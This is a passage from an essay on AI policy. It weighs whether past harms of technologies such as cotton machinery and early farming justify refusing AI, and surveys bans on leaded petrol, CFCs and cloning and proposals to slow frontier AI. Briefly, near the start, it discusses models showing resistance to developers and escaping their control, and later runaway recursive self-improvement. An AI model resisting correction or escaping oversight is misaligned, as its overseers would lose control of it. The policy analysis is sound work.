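The number of steps in these arguments is a poor guide to their strength. Suleyman's argument has few steps, but the crucial one is untested. Kulveit and co-authors describe a longer chain, in which later steps would speed up earlier ones, so each step becomes more likely as others occur. Barnett's argument lacks this reinforcement at its weakest step, because the more intrusive a ban became, the more people would want to end it.

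A law could make a pause expire unless legislators voted to renew it. But a deadline doesn't bind a later majority that wants to go further, as the German moratorium shows. A threshold based on computing power would be harder to maintain, because as training methods improved, people could build dangerous systems below it, and regulators would face constant pressure to lower it. Barnett expects a modest ban to reach people's laptops this way. A law could instead limit inspection powers from the start, for example by allowing searches of large data centres but never of personal computers. If training later became cheap enough to do at home, the pause would fail without leading to a police state.

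Developers could stop Suleyman's slope more easily, provided they checked models for signs of resistance before release. If welfare training caused trouble, they could leave it out of the next version. This would be harder once a capable model had escaped their control.

People hand over decisions to AI a few at a time, so there is no obvious point at which to stop. The law could reserve certain decisions for people, such as criminal sentences and the use of lethal force, and require that whoever signs them has the time and information to refuse. Without that requirement, the signature could become a formality. Companies can also set a limit on a single task. According to *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic holds that it would be unsafe for Claude to build its own successor without meaningful human oversight and understanding.

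That line is in a sensible place, because a system that designs the next one could affect every later decision. But a company that keeps to it may fall behind rivals that don't, and that pressure drives the whole slope. The line would therefore probably hold only if the law applied it to every company. Regulators would also need to know how close each company was to crossing it. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research wants companies to tell governments how much of their AI development they have automated. The share of code that AI writes would be a poor measure by itself, since a company whose engineers understand and check all of that code has kept more control than one that automates half as much and checks nothing.

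## Do the past costs of technology count decisively against it?

People who reject the warnings about AI often point out that society survived its earlier technologies and became richer and healthier. Some critics reply that this is mostly true of people born later, and that many who lived through the changes paid heavily for them. Taken as a reason to refuse new technologies, the reply becomes the following argument:

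- Major technologies did grave harm to the people who lived through their adoption.
- People should refuse any practice that does such harm.
- So people should have refused those technologies, and they should refuse AI if it is like them.

Two recent essays defend something like the first premise, though neither endorses the whole argument. In *The Doomers Were Right* (2025), the blogger algon33 revisits warnings that optimists like to list as false alarms. Machines did put textile workers out of work, coffee houses did help to breed revolutions, and books did make people worse at reciting long poems from memory. Since optimists chose these examples, algon33 can't be accused of picking only the alarms that came true. But the essay offers little evidence, and some of its claims are doubtful, such as that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. The essay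 also calls the changes "worth it on net, in my view".

David Manheim (2026), in *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, argues more broadly that farming and industry, which he considers the two largest technological revolutions, both harmed "the vast majority of those immediately affected". He accepts that the long-run effects were good, but doesn't think this should have mattered to people at the time. He also includes writing, iron and electronic communication, but he got the case against them by asking ChatGPT what he admits was a leading question. His argument therefore depends mostly on farming and industry, which economic historians and archaeologists have studied closely.

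### Wages in early industry

Cotton is the best-documented case. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, machines had cut this to 300 hours (Acemoglu and Johnson 2024, *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*). People still wove cloth by hand, usually at home, so cheap yarn made weavers busy and prosperous. In the best years, before 1800, some reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

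A handloom weaver's average weekly wage then fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820. After allowing for prices, the fall was more than half, and it left weavers with about a quarter of what they had earned at the peak. A parliamentary committee averaged the weights of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat that a week's wage would buy, and found that the average fell from 281 pounds around 1800 to 103 pounds around 1820.

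Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, estimates that the weavers made up 10% of the male workforce in 1820, and describes similar losses in other trades. Machines eventually cut the price of plain lace from 100 shillings a square yard to sixpence, and the thousands of women who had made it in their cottages lost their livelihoods.

But the power loom explains only part of the weavers' decline. Pay for weaving began to drop soon after 1800, yet in 1813 Britain had only about 2,400 power looms, compared with more than 200,000 handloom weavers. Weaving was easy to learn, and the number of weavers grew by nearly a third between 1806 and 1820, which probably also pushed down their pay. The looms did most of their damage from the 1820s on.

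Other workers did better. Allen finds that builders' wages rose steadily, the wages of men in cotton mills rose after a dip during the wars with France, and farm wages held steady. Because wages rose in some trades and collapsed in others, the average real wage was roughly flat from 1770 to 1840. The Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels' Pause?* (2019) quotes figures from Allen's earlier work, in which output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 but real wages rose by only 12%. Allen's *Engels' pause* (2009) named this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of Manchester in the 1840s. In Allen's account, profits took a growing share of national income until about the middle of the century, when wages began to keep pace with output.

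Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, disputes part of this account. Crafts agrees that output per worker grew faster than the purchasing power of wages, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true because the goods workers bought rose in price relative to the goods they made. Crafts attributes the slow wage growth mainly to technology that was still improving slowly. In the working-paper version, Crafts concludes that the Industrial Revolution does not provide a historical example of machines badly reducing labour's share.

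Economists disagree about why the average worker gained so little, but nobody seriously disputes what happened to the weavers. Neither Allen nor Crafts supports Manheim's claim about the vast majority, at least on pay. Workers as a whole missed out on much of the growth, but their average wage did not fall.

### Deaths and heights in early industry

Manheim also says that death rates rose sharply in the middle of the nineteenth century, especially among children in the towns. Davenport (2020), in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*, confirms that deaths among children aged one to four increased from about 1830, but doubts that industry was the main cause. Deaths rose in villages as well as factory towns, and also in Sweden, which had little industry. English life expectancy rose during the first sixty years of industrialisation, from about 1760 to 1820, and then stagnated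 until about 1870.

Davenport mainly suspects scarlet fever. Doctors had long known it as a disease that seldom killed, but in the 1830s the bacterium seems to have become far more dangerous. By the 1850s and 1860s, scarlet fever caused 13% to 15% of deaths at ages one to four in England and Wales. It became milder again after 1870, just as child deaths fell. Davenport can't measure how much of the original rise it caused, because few places recorded causes of death before the late 1840s.

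Other historians blame the towns more. Szreter and Mooney estimated that life expectancy in the largest towns was 29 or 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s, and held local politicians responsible for refusing to spend money on public health. Davenport answers that these estimates depend on records from just three cities. Even so, towns were deadlier than villages. As *Mortality, migration and epidemiological change in English cities, 1600-1870* points out, the urban population grew from 4.2 million to 14 million during the decades of stagnation, so many people moved to places where they were more likely to die young.

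The evidence from people's heights is also mixed. Military recruits and prisoners born in Britain in the middle of the century were shorter than those born earlier, which may be a sign of childhood hunger or illness. But French and Swedish conscripts grew taller over the same century, even though child deaths had risen in those countries too.

### The first farmers

Manheim says that farming brought about ten thousand years of much worse health and shorter lives. The evidence comes mostly from skeletons, which can show poor health because children who are often hungry or ill tend to become shorter adults. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found declining height in 14 analyses of early farming populations from several continents. The usual explanation is that farmers ate a narrower range of foods, faced famine when crops failed, and caught more diseases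 because they lived close together.

One difficulty is that populations also differ in height for genetic reasons, and farming often spread with migrants. Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to separate genetic causes from others. For 167 prehistoric Europeans, they compared the height predicted from DNA with the height estimated from bones. Relative to these predictions, early farmers were on average 3.8 centimetres shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them. After the researchers also adjusted for ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.8 centimetres, and a gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in eight. Later Europeans regained the lost height over several thousand years.

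The largest comparison gives Manheim less support. In *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (2023), Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues estimated the heights of 3,507 people from 366 sites in seven regions. In most regions people had become smaller before they took up farming, so farming can't have caused that part of the decline. In China and the Middle East, where people domesticated local plants over thousands of years, body size stayed fairly stable after they took up farming. In South Asia it fell, and *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians* estimates that men became about nine centimetres shorter. In northern Europe it rose, perhaps because people began to drink milk.

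Researchers also disagree about what skeletons can show. Bones take time to show disease, so a child who dies quickly leaves a healthier-looking skeleton than one who survives a long illness. McFadden, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Optimism to Opportunity*, review this problem, known as the osteological paradox, and accept that a healthier population can leave sicker-looking remains. Smaller bodies may also reflect more than poor health. People in the central Mediterranean were shortest while the population was growing, and *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* suggests that women's bodies may have put more energy into bearing children and less into growth.

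Many early farmers probably had worse childhoods than their ancestors, but the evidence doesn't establish a worldwide decline lasting ten thousand years, and height is a poor guide to how long people lived. The argument's first premise is therefore true if it means that major technologies have gravely harmed large groups of people, but doubtful if it means that they harmed nearly everyone who lived through them.

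### Costs, benefits and the people who get them

The second premise is that people should refuse any practice that does such harm. As stated, it ignores benefits. Road accidents kill many people every year, but hardly anyone wants to abolish roads, because people need them to reach hospitals, jobs and friends. An economist would say that the harms of industry must be weighed against the enormous gains in wealth and health that came later.

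A defender of the premise can answer that justifying harms by their benefits works best when the same people receive both. A patient who accepts a painful operation expects to benefit from it personally. The weavers of 1820 suffered, but the prosperity that followed went largely to other people, many of them not yet born.

A simple case with invented numbers separates the issues. Suppose that a new technology costs everyone alive 10 units of welfare a year for 60 years and afterwards gives everyone 20 units a year, and that the population stays the same size. By year 60 the loss is 600 units per place in the population. It takes another 30 years to make this up, so the total breaks even in year 90. Nobody who died before year 60 gained anything. If everyone lives to 70, their lifetime results are as follows:

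| Born | Dies | Total loss | Total gain | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years before adoption | Year 60 | 600 | 0 | −600 |
| Year of adoption | Year 70 | 600 | 200 | −400 |
| Year 14 | Year 84 | 460 | 480 | +20 |
| Year 30 | Year 100 | 300 | 800 | +500 |
| Year 60 | Year 130 | 0 | 1,400 | +1,400 |

Everyone alive when the technology is adopted loses overall, and so does everyone born in the next 13 years. But someone who adds up welfare across all generations, counting each equally, will approve of the technology as long as its benefits last beyond year 90. Manheim notes that the philosopher Toby Ord's optimism about long-term progress relies on this kind of view.

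The conclusion changes if later welfare counts for less. With a discount of 1% a year, the total doesn't break even until about year 113. At 2% it never does, even if the benefits last forever, because they count for less than a third of their full value by the time they begin.

If all generations start from the same level, someone who gives priority to the worst off will reject the technology, because without it nobody falls below that level. Someone who thinks it wrong to impose serious losses on people who have neither agreed to them nor been compensated will also reject it. The person-affecting view, which Bostrom used to argue for taking large risks with superintelligence, supports rejection here, because nearly all the people who would exist with or without the technology lose from it.

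Comparing individual complaints could support either adoption or refusal. Adoption would make no one lose more than 600 units, while refusal would deprive someone born in year 60 of 1,400. If the person born in year 60 has a legitimate complaint, it is the larger one. But people who think that causing a loss is worse than failing to provide a benefit may still side with the person who loses 600.

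So the objection about benefits shows that the second premise is false as an absolute rule, but the technology is then acceptable only on some moral views. The invented case also leaves out the possibility of compensating the people who lose. In Britain, output per worker was already rising while the weavers grew poor, so some of the new wealth could have gone to them. A society that doesn't try to compensate such workers can't excuse their losses as an unavoidable result of progress.

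### A harsh starting point

The industrial revolution should be compared with the baseline, meaning what would have happened without the technology. Accounts of it tend to use life today or an imagined countryside of healthy villagers instead, but life before the factories was also dangerous. In mid-eighteenth-century London, between 300 and 400 of every 1,000 babies died before their first birthday. By 1850, according to Davenport, even Liverpool and Manchester had infant death rates no higher than those of small market towns a century earlier. One of Manheim's readers adds that children worked long before factories existed, because most families were too poor to do without their labour.

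The size of the weavers' loss also depends on the baseline. Their income fell by three quarters from its peak around 1800, but it had risen that high only because machines had made yarn cheap. In the 1770s, Allen reports, weavers earned about as much as farm workers and builders' labourers. A fair estimate of how cotton machinery as a whole affected them would start from the 1770s and show a smaller loss.

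Many of them still ended up worse off, though. The boom drew tens of thousands of people into weaving who might otherwise have worked on farms, where wages held steady. They could not easily go back, and the factories had few jobs for them before the 1820s. By the 1830s, many of those still weaving worked 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week, for much less money than earlier weavers had earned. And the right baseline for judging the power loom alone is a Britain that already had spinning machines, where weavers prospered for a time.

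A harsh baseline can show that a technology did less harm than people think, but it doesn't excuse the harm that remains. If a factory poisons a well, its owner can't escape blame by pointing out that the villagers used to die of cholera. The baseline does remove most of the blame in the scarlet fever case, because those children would probably have died anyway.

### Machines, laws and power

Some economists hold that much of the harm came from the way Britain was governed. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and the law prevented workers from bargaining together for higher pay. When perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester in 1819 to demand political reform, the authorities broke up the meeting by force. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers share in the gains from a technology only if it creates new work for them or enough extra demand for their existing work,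 and only if they also have enough power to claim a share. British workers lacked that power in the early decades, and the new work became widespread only after about 1850.

Slavery is the starkest example. The cotton gin, which separates cotton fibres from the seeds, helped American planters raise output from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821. Enslaved people grew much of that cotton, and as the crop expanded, planters worked them harder and moved many of them by force across the Deep South. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that some histories of the British cotton industry praise the American supply without mentioning this. A law against slavery would have prevented that harm without banning the gin.

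If the law was to blame, the remedy is to change the law, and the second premise is wrong that the machine should be refused. The best reply is that people adopt a technology in the society they have. An adviser in 1793 who knew that Congress would not abolish slavery would have had good reason to fear the cotton gin, whatever it might have done in a country of free farmers.

Machines can also change who has power. Spinners could use the early hand-driven machines at home, but the larger ones needed factories, which let owners decide who worked and on what terms. Manheim suggests that technologies of production and coordination often favour people who are already powerful. The factories fit this pattern well, though he offers it as a rough explanation and hasn't tested it on a fair sample of technologies.

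This exchange is relevant to AI because institutions have improved since 1820. Another reader of Manheim's essay compares AI to oil, which has ruined some badly governed countries but made Norway rich. Manheim doubts the comparison is fair, since oil is a smaller part of Norway's economy. But he agrees that institutions matter and that regulation stopped the worst abuses of the industrial revolution. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative similarly expects workers to need political and bargaining power to get their share of the gains from AI. Gradual disempowerment, if it happens, would weaken that power.

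### What people could have known

Perhaps it is unfair to judge the past by what we know now. The first farmers could not have foreseen their descendants' diets or diseases. The change took many generations, and each step may have made sense to the people who took it. One reader told Manheim that he would gladly accept poorer health in exchange for a larger community and more surviving children, but withdrew the claim after reflecting that nobody at the time could have known where the change would lead.

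The excuse is weaker for the power loom. In 1817 the economist John Barton wrote to David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, to argue that machines could reduce the demand for labour. Ricardo rejected the idea, and in 1819 assured the House of Commons that machinery had not reduced it. By 1821 he had changed his mind and added a chapter to his main book to say so. Historians disagree about why and how far his view changed, but Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably influenced him. The weavers had been petitioning Parliament for years.

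Workers rioted against spinning machines in 1779, but those who lost their jobs soon found work in weaving, which was booming and still done by hand. Many economists concluded from this that new machines would always be equally painless, but weavers had no such trade to move into when machines took over their work. People who rely on the argument from false alarms risk making the economists' mistake today.

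Ignorance can excuse the people who made a choice, but it doesn't make the choice good for those it hurt. The excuse also weakens with each new case, because anyone who introduces a labour-saving technology now knows about the weavers and can prepare for a similar outcome. That knowledge may strengthen the case for planning more than the case for refusal, since people can sometimes prevent a harm they foresee.

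### Judging with changed values

algon33 calls the old changes worthwhile "in my view", and the qualification is important. People who grew up with books don't feel the loss of a culture that knew its poems by heart. algon33 suspects that people of the past would find our lives impoverished in several ways, because we seldom sing together for entertainment and no longer let children roam alone. If technologies change what people value, later generations will tend to approve of those technologies, which makes their approval weaker evidence that the change was good.

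To take an extreme case, suppose a drug made people lonely and also made them stop caring about friendship. Everyone who took it would be satisfied, but we would not accept their satisfaction as proof that it was harmless. Similarly, a defender of AI who predicts that our grandchildren will be happy with it has to show that they will have good reasons to be, not just that they will be used to it.

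Values can change without being corrupted, though. Most people now think that slavery is monstrous and that women should vote, and they can explain why in terms their ancestors could have understood. Critics of technology face the same difficulty, because their values are modern too. When they condemn child labour in the mills, they apply a standard that many parents in 1820 did not share and were too poor to follow.

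Disagreements about values matter little when we judge the worst historical costs of technology. People in nearly every culture have thought it bad to go hungry or to bury a child, and the weavers complained about their wages at the time, by their own standards. Such disagreements matter much more for the loss of memorised poetry or the decline of religious authority. The people who warned of these changes and the people who came after them would describe the same facts but judge them differently.

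### Different people would have been born

Without farming or industry, none of the people now alive would exist. Who is born depends on which couples meet and when they conceive a child, and technologies on that scale changed both for almost everyone. Someone who wishes Britain had rejected factories therefore seems committed to wishing never to have been born, which few people do.

It doesn't follow that the factories were justified. A woman whose grandparents met as refugees can be glad to be alive and still condemn the war that drove them from their homes. In any case, the objection doesn't apply to the people the argument is mainly about. The weavers of 1806 would have existed whether or not anyone built another power loom, so the looms made those particular people worse off.

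The objection also weakens the case for the benefits, because on the person-affecting view refusing industry would not have deprived us of anything. In the invented case, the person born in year 60 could no longer complain of losing 1,400 units. Someone who wants to count the later gains has to say that the world is better if it contains people with good lives, whoever they are.

One reader of Manheim's essay takes that position about farming. Individual farmers may have been worse off than hunter-gatherers, but there were so many more of them that by the year 1000 there were probably more well-off people alive than there had been people in total in 10,000 BC. Total welfare may therefore have risen even if the average fell. Manheim replied that this is little comfort to people who are about to become worse off. Both are right by their own measures, and more evidence from skeletons would not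 settle which measure to use.

### Vaccines and sanitation

The argument is also open to a reductio. A rule against major technologies would have excluded vaccines, sewers and clean water, which changed human life about as much as the power loom did. Davenport credits smallpox vaccination with an important part in the rise of life expectancy after 1800, so rejecting it because of what was happening to weavers would have let many children die.

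Read strictly, the second premise avoids this consequence, since it forbids only practices that do grave harm, and vaccination helped people from the start. Manheim himself treats vaccines and sanitation as exceptions, along with refrigerators, washing machines and bicycles. But vaccines have injured some of their first users, for example when manufacturers failed to inactivate the polio virus properly. If a grave injury to anyone is enough to forbid a practice, the premise rules out vaccines after all. If such injuries are allowed because the same population gained far more, then applying the premise involves weighing harms against benefits, and this has to be done for other technologies as well.

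Manheim explains the exceptions by suggesting that technologies that directly benefit their users tend to be good from the start, while those that change how people produce things or organise themselves tend to do harm first. The distinction makes sense, because a vaccine protects the person who receives it, whereas the owner of a loom can profit from it at the weavers' expense. However, Manheim derived the principle from cases whose outcomes he already knew. Electricity is a difficult case for the principle because it transformed production, yet one reader argued that it was useful almost immediately to the people connected to it. Manheim agreed that this was arguable.

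Some uses of AI do direct good, such as helping to design a vaccine, while others, such as replacing a firm's clerks, may enrich the owner at the clerks' expense. The same model might do both. The harms of past technologies could justify rejecting AI as a whole only if people had no way to accept some uses without the others. But those harms are a reason to ask, about each use, who will bear the losses and whether anyone will compensate them.

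### Coming right in the end

All these objections assume that AI resembles earlier technologies, which some pessimists deny. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that recursive self-improvement will begin within two to ten years and make the models far more capable than critics think possible. If that is right, the history of cotton is a poor guide to AI, whether one finds that history reassuring or alarming.

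Manheim recognises the problem of choosing a reference class and doubts how much can be learned from so few cases. He still gives two-to-one odds that, if people look back from a moderately good future with superintelligence in 2040, they will widely agree there was a period when AI was clearly doing more harm than good. This forecast assumes that the future turns out well and doesn't estimate how likely that is.

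The optimists' reply that technology "came right in the end" likewise depends on someone being alive at the end to enjoy the benefits. Suppose that the technology in the invented case kills everyone in year 30. The result is a net loss of 300 units for each place in the population, plus the loss of everything that the people who died, and perhaps their descendants, would otherwise have had. No later gain can make up for it. The recovery of British wages after 1850 shows that a society can come through a painful change if it survives, but it doesn't address the fear of extinction.

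Past costs are equally poor evidence that extinction is likely. Britain's cotton weavers lost their living because machines could do their work more cheaply and because they had no power to claim a share of the gains. None of those machines pursued aims of its own, and Britain's population grew throughout the period. We should expect to find ruined weavers in the history of cotton whether superintelligence has a 1% or a 50% chance of killing everyone.

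## What it takes to justify rejecting a technology

A successful reductio refutes a principle, but that isn't enough to decide what to do about a technology. Leaded petrol made engines run better but poisoned children for decades. It shows that at least one useful thing should not have been built, which refutes the principle that people should build whatever is useful, but it doesn't show that AI should not be built. Electricity similarly refutes the principle that governments should ban whatever is risky, without showing that anyone should build AI. Both principles are probably false, so refuting one doesn't establish the other.

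To justify a refusal, people need facts about the particular technology. Suppose a government is considering a ban on a new weedkiller that may harm wild bees. Its ministers would need:

- An estimate of the harm with the weedkiller and without it. Farmers who can't buy it may go back to an older product that is worse for bees.
- A reason why a narrower rule or a delay would not do. The government could forbid spraying while crops are in flower, or hold the product back for a year of field trials.
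- A way to enforce the ban at a tolerable cost. Smuggling might make the ban useless, and searching every barn might be worse than the weedkiller.
- An account of the benefits forgone, including who would lose them.
- Some treatment of irreversibility. A shrunken bee population can recover in a few years, but an extinct species can't.

Strength on one item can make up for weakness on another. If the product might wipe out every pollinator in the country, even an expensive and only partly effective ban could be worth having. People who argue for selling the weedkiller need the same facts, and versions of the precautionary principle differ mainly over who has to supply them. Historical costs, such as the income that handloom weavers lost, help with estimating harm but with little else on the list.

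### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that uncertainty gives people an extra reason to delay a step they can't reverse, such as building on wild land, if they expect to learn more about its effects. If they wait, they can still choose between building and keeping the land wild once they know more.

An example with invented numbers for the weedkiller shows how this works. Suppose it is worth 100 units to the country if it is harmless, but there is a 15% chance that it would wipe out a species of bee, a net loss of 400 units. Selling it now is worth 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 400, or 25 units on average, so a minister who had to make a permanent decision today should allow it. But suppose that a year of trials would reveal any danger, and that the delay would reduce the benefit to 90 units. The government would then sell the weedkiller only if it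 was harmless, so waiting would be worth 0.85 × 90, or 76.5 units on average.

| Situation | Sell now | Wait a year, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is permanent and trials would reveal the danger | 25 | 76.5 |
| The loss is permanent and trials would reveal nothing | 25 | 16.5 |
| The bees would recover, at a total loss of 20, and trials would reveal the danger | 82 | 76.5 |

Waiting is better only in the top row. In the middle row the government learns nothing and loses a year's benefit. In the bottom row the government does better to sell the weedkiller and withdraw it if bees start dying. The trials don't have to be very good to justify the wait, though. If they never raise a false alarm, a 15% chance of catching a real danger is enough.

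The case for delaying AI depends partly on what researchers could learn during the delay. Amodei considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the forecaster Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years. If Lifland is right, a short delay is closer to the middle row than Amodei expects.

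The economist Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, draws a different lesson from irreversibility. Since people can't foresee many of a technology's effects, Gans recommends experimenting with AI on a small scale while any damage is limited, and changing institutions so that its adoption is easier to reverse. This is good advice about AI tutors, which a government can try in ten schools and then remove. It helps less with a system that might escape its developers' control, because an experiment with that system might not stay small.

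Delay can cause permanent losses too. Sick people die while they wait, which is why Bostrom's threshold of acceptable risk for launching superintelligence can be high. A rival state might also use the time to take the lead. Arrow and Fisher's argument favours waiting only when waiting keeps more options open than acting does.

### The reversal test

People may also refuse a technology merely because they are used to living without it. Psychologists call such a preference for the way things are "status quo bias." In a well-known experiment, the economist Jack Knetsch gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered to swap each student's item for the other. About 90% of each group kept what they had, although they had not chosen it.

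Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for this bias in 2006, in a paper about whether people should use medicine to make themselves more intelligent. Anyone who thinks that raising a quantity such as intelligence would be bad, and that lowering it would also be bad, has to explain why the present level is the best one. There may be a good explanation, such as that evolution tuned the quantity, that the change itself would be expensive or disruptive, or that its risks outweigh the gain. If nobody can offer one, bias becomes a likely explanation of the objection.

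We can apply the test to people who want to refuse more capable AI by asking whether the world would be better off with less capable AI, such as the models of 2022. Anyone who says yes is not attached to the status quo, but anyone who says no needs a reason to think that further gains would do harm when earlier ones did good. Many signatories of the October 2025 call have such a reason, because they believe people can control AI tools but not superintelligence. That belief explains why the danger would rise suddenly at some level of capability, but it needs evidence. It also gives them no reason to stop at today's level if the dangerous level is still far off.

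For people who want to press ahead, the speed of progress is a better quantity to test. A critic can ask anyone who says that slowing down would be a disaster whether governments should pay to double the speed. Huang, who wants the industry to go as fast as it can, could consistently say yes. Anyone who says no has to explain why competition among a few companies has produced the right speed, even though most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Amodei also says that progress accelerated drastically in about the summer of 2026, so someone who was content with the speed that spring would need a reason to object to returning to it.

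Bostrom and Ord add a second version, the double reversal test, in which something first pushes the quantity away from its present level. Suppose an earthquake disables half the world's factories for advanced chips, and governments build new ones to keep AI progress at its old speed. Engineers then repair the damaged factories, so progress will speed up unless someone closes some of them. A person who would leave them all open but would oppose building the same extra factories today seems to favor each option mainly because it requires no action.

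Neither version can show which speed is best. An advocate of slowing down can also pass the test by pointing out that people can speed up later if they go too slowly, but a catastrophe may be irreversible.

### Technologies that people refused or withdrew

Gans mentions two products that the American engineer Thomas Midgley developed and governments later banned: a lead additive that stopped engines from knocking, and Freon, a gas for refrigerators.

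Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. After several workers died making the lead additive, an official American committee concluded in 1926 that there were no good grounds for a ban but that research should continue. The industry paid for most of that research over the next four decades. Evidence about children finally settled the matter. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and colleagues reported that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on intelligence tests, and national surveys found that lead in people's blood fell as petrol contained less of it. Refiners had other ways to prevent engine knock. In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency calculated that the benefits of removing nearly all the lead would far exceed the cost.

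Freon belongs to a group of gases called CFCs. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production, before researchers had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole. The gases last for decades in the air, so waiting for certainty would have made more damage unavoidable. Governments began with partial cuts and tightened them as the evidence and the substitutes improved. They also restricted trade with countries that didn't join the agreement. Enforcement has worked fairly well, partly because scientists can detect cheating by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018 they found unexpected emissions of one CFC, later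 traced much of the increase to eastern China, and then saw emissions fall.

In 1995 governments banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. They had no casualty figures, so they relied on medical evidence. Doctors knew from accidents and experiments that a laser could instantly destroy a retina, and they had no treatment for it. The ban was narrow, since armies may still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. It has no inspectors, but a country would gain little by breaking it, since its army can already shoot enemy soldiers and seldom needs to blind them.

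Human reproductive cloning became a practical question in 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the only lamb from 277 attempts. Many cloned animals died before or soon after birth. An American bioethics commission concluded that using the technique to create a child would be unsafe, and proposed a ban that would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. Congress never passed one, but many other countries banned the practice, including Britain, which continued to allow research on cloned embryos. Few people lost much from these bans, because infertile couples had other treatments. The safety evidence supports a ban only while cloning remains dangerous, so a permanent ban needs a separate moral argument, and people disagree about the moral arguments.

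Nuclear power is more contentious. The 2011 accident at Fukushima persuaded Angela Merkel that even a technically advanced country could not rule out a disaster, and Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023. Critics say the government paid too little attention to what would replace them. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that burning more coal and gas instead had caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. Defenders answer that such averages leave out the small chance of a terrible accident and the problem of waste, and that Germany could have closed its coal plants first. The two sides disagree about how much harm comes from giving up nuclear power and how much weight to give a rare catastrophe.

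The four refusals that most people now accept required little sacrifice in comparison, because lead and CFCs had substitutes and few people needed blinding lasers or cloned children. These cases can't show how often refusals succeed, since there are only four and they are well known for having worked. But they suggest why superintelligence is a harder case. People who think only superintelligence will cure most diseases see no substitute for it, and a state that secretly built a superintelligence it could control would gain far more than one that secretly built a blinding laser.

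### Amodei's slowdown

The first of three current proposals calls for a narrower rule rather than rejecting the technology. In September 2026, Amodei called on companies to improve their models more slowly without halting training. The proposal has three steps: leading companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

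In November, Amodei added an outline for American legislation. Under the passages Lifland quotes, companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) or using one internally, and the government could block a model that presented an unacceptable risk to the public. The outline would also impose a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which nobody could use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. The waiting period is meant to keep recursive self-improvement from running out of control.

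Amodei supplies three of the things a refusal needs: a detailed account of the benefits at stake, a narrower rule, and a plan for using the time gained. Critics mostly doubt that the time gained would be enough. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, well short of the year or two that Amodei wants. During the wait, researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates come from models by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so they are not independent. Lifland also describes the uncertainty as high.

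Anthropic itself has adopted a wait of only 14 days. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), it has also postponed its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. In Lifland's model, this postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. But the length of that delay is a poor measure of the postponement's value, because Amodei says the company used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

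The other main complaint is about enforcement. Amodei compares the outside evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The media scholar Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors work only because serious government penalties back them, and that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. The legal power to block models that Amodei proposed two months later partly answers this objection.

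How far this goes depends on when the government could block a model. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a confidential Anthropic draft bill, leaked in October, would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates objected that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it. In November Amodei also opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm and wanted states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with both points but still considers Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully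 inadequate".

American law does not bind China. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that Trump has rejected a slowdown because he wants to keep the American lead, and that a Chinese spokesman dismissed calls for one as fearmongering. Lifland concludes that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese companies somewhat, because the American models they draw on would be less capable. That makes acting alone less of a disadvantage, but many years of delay would still need an agreement with China.

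### The call for a conditional prohibition

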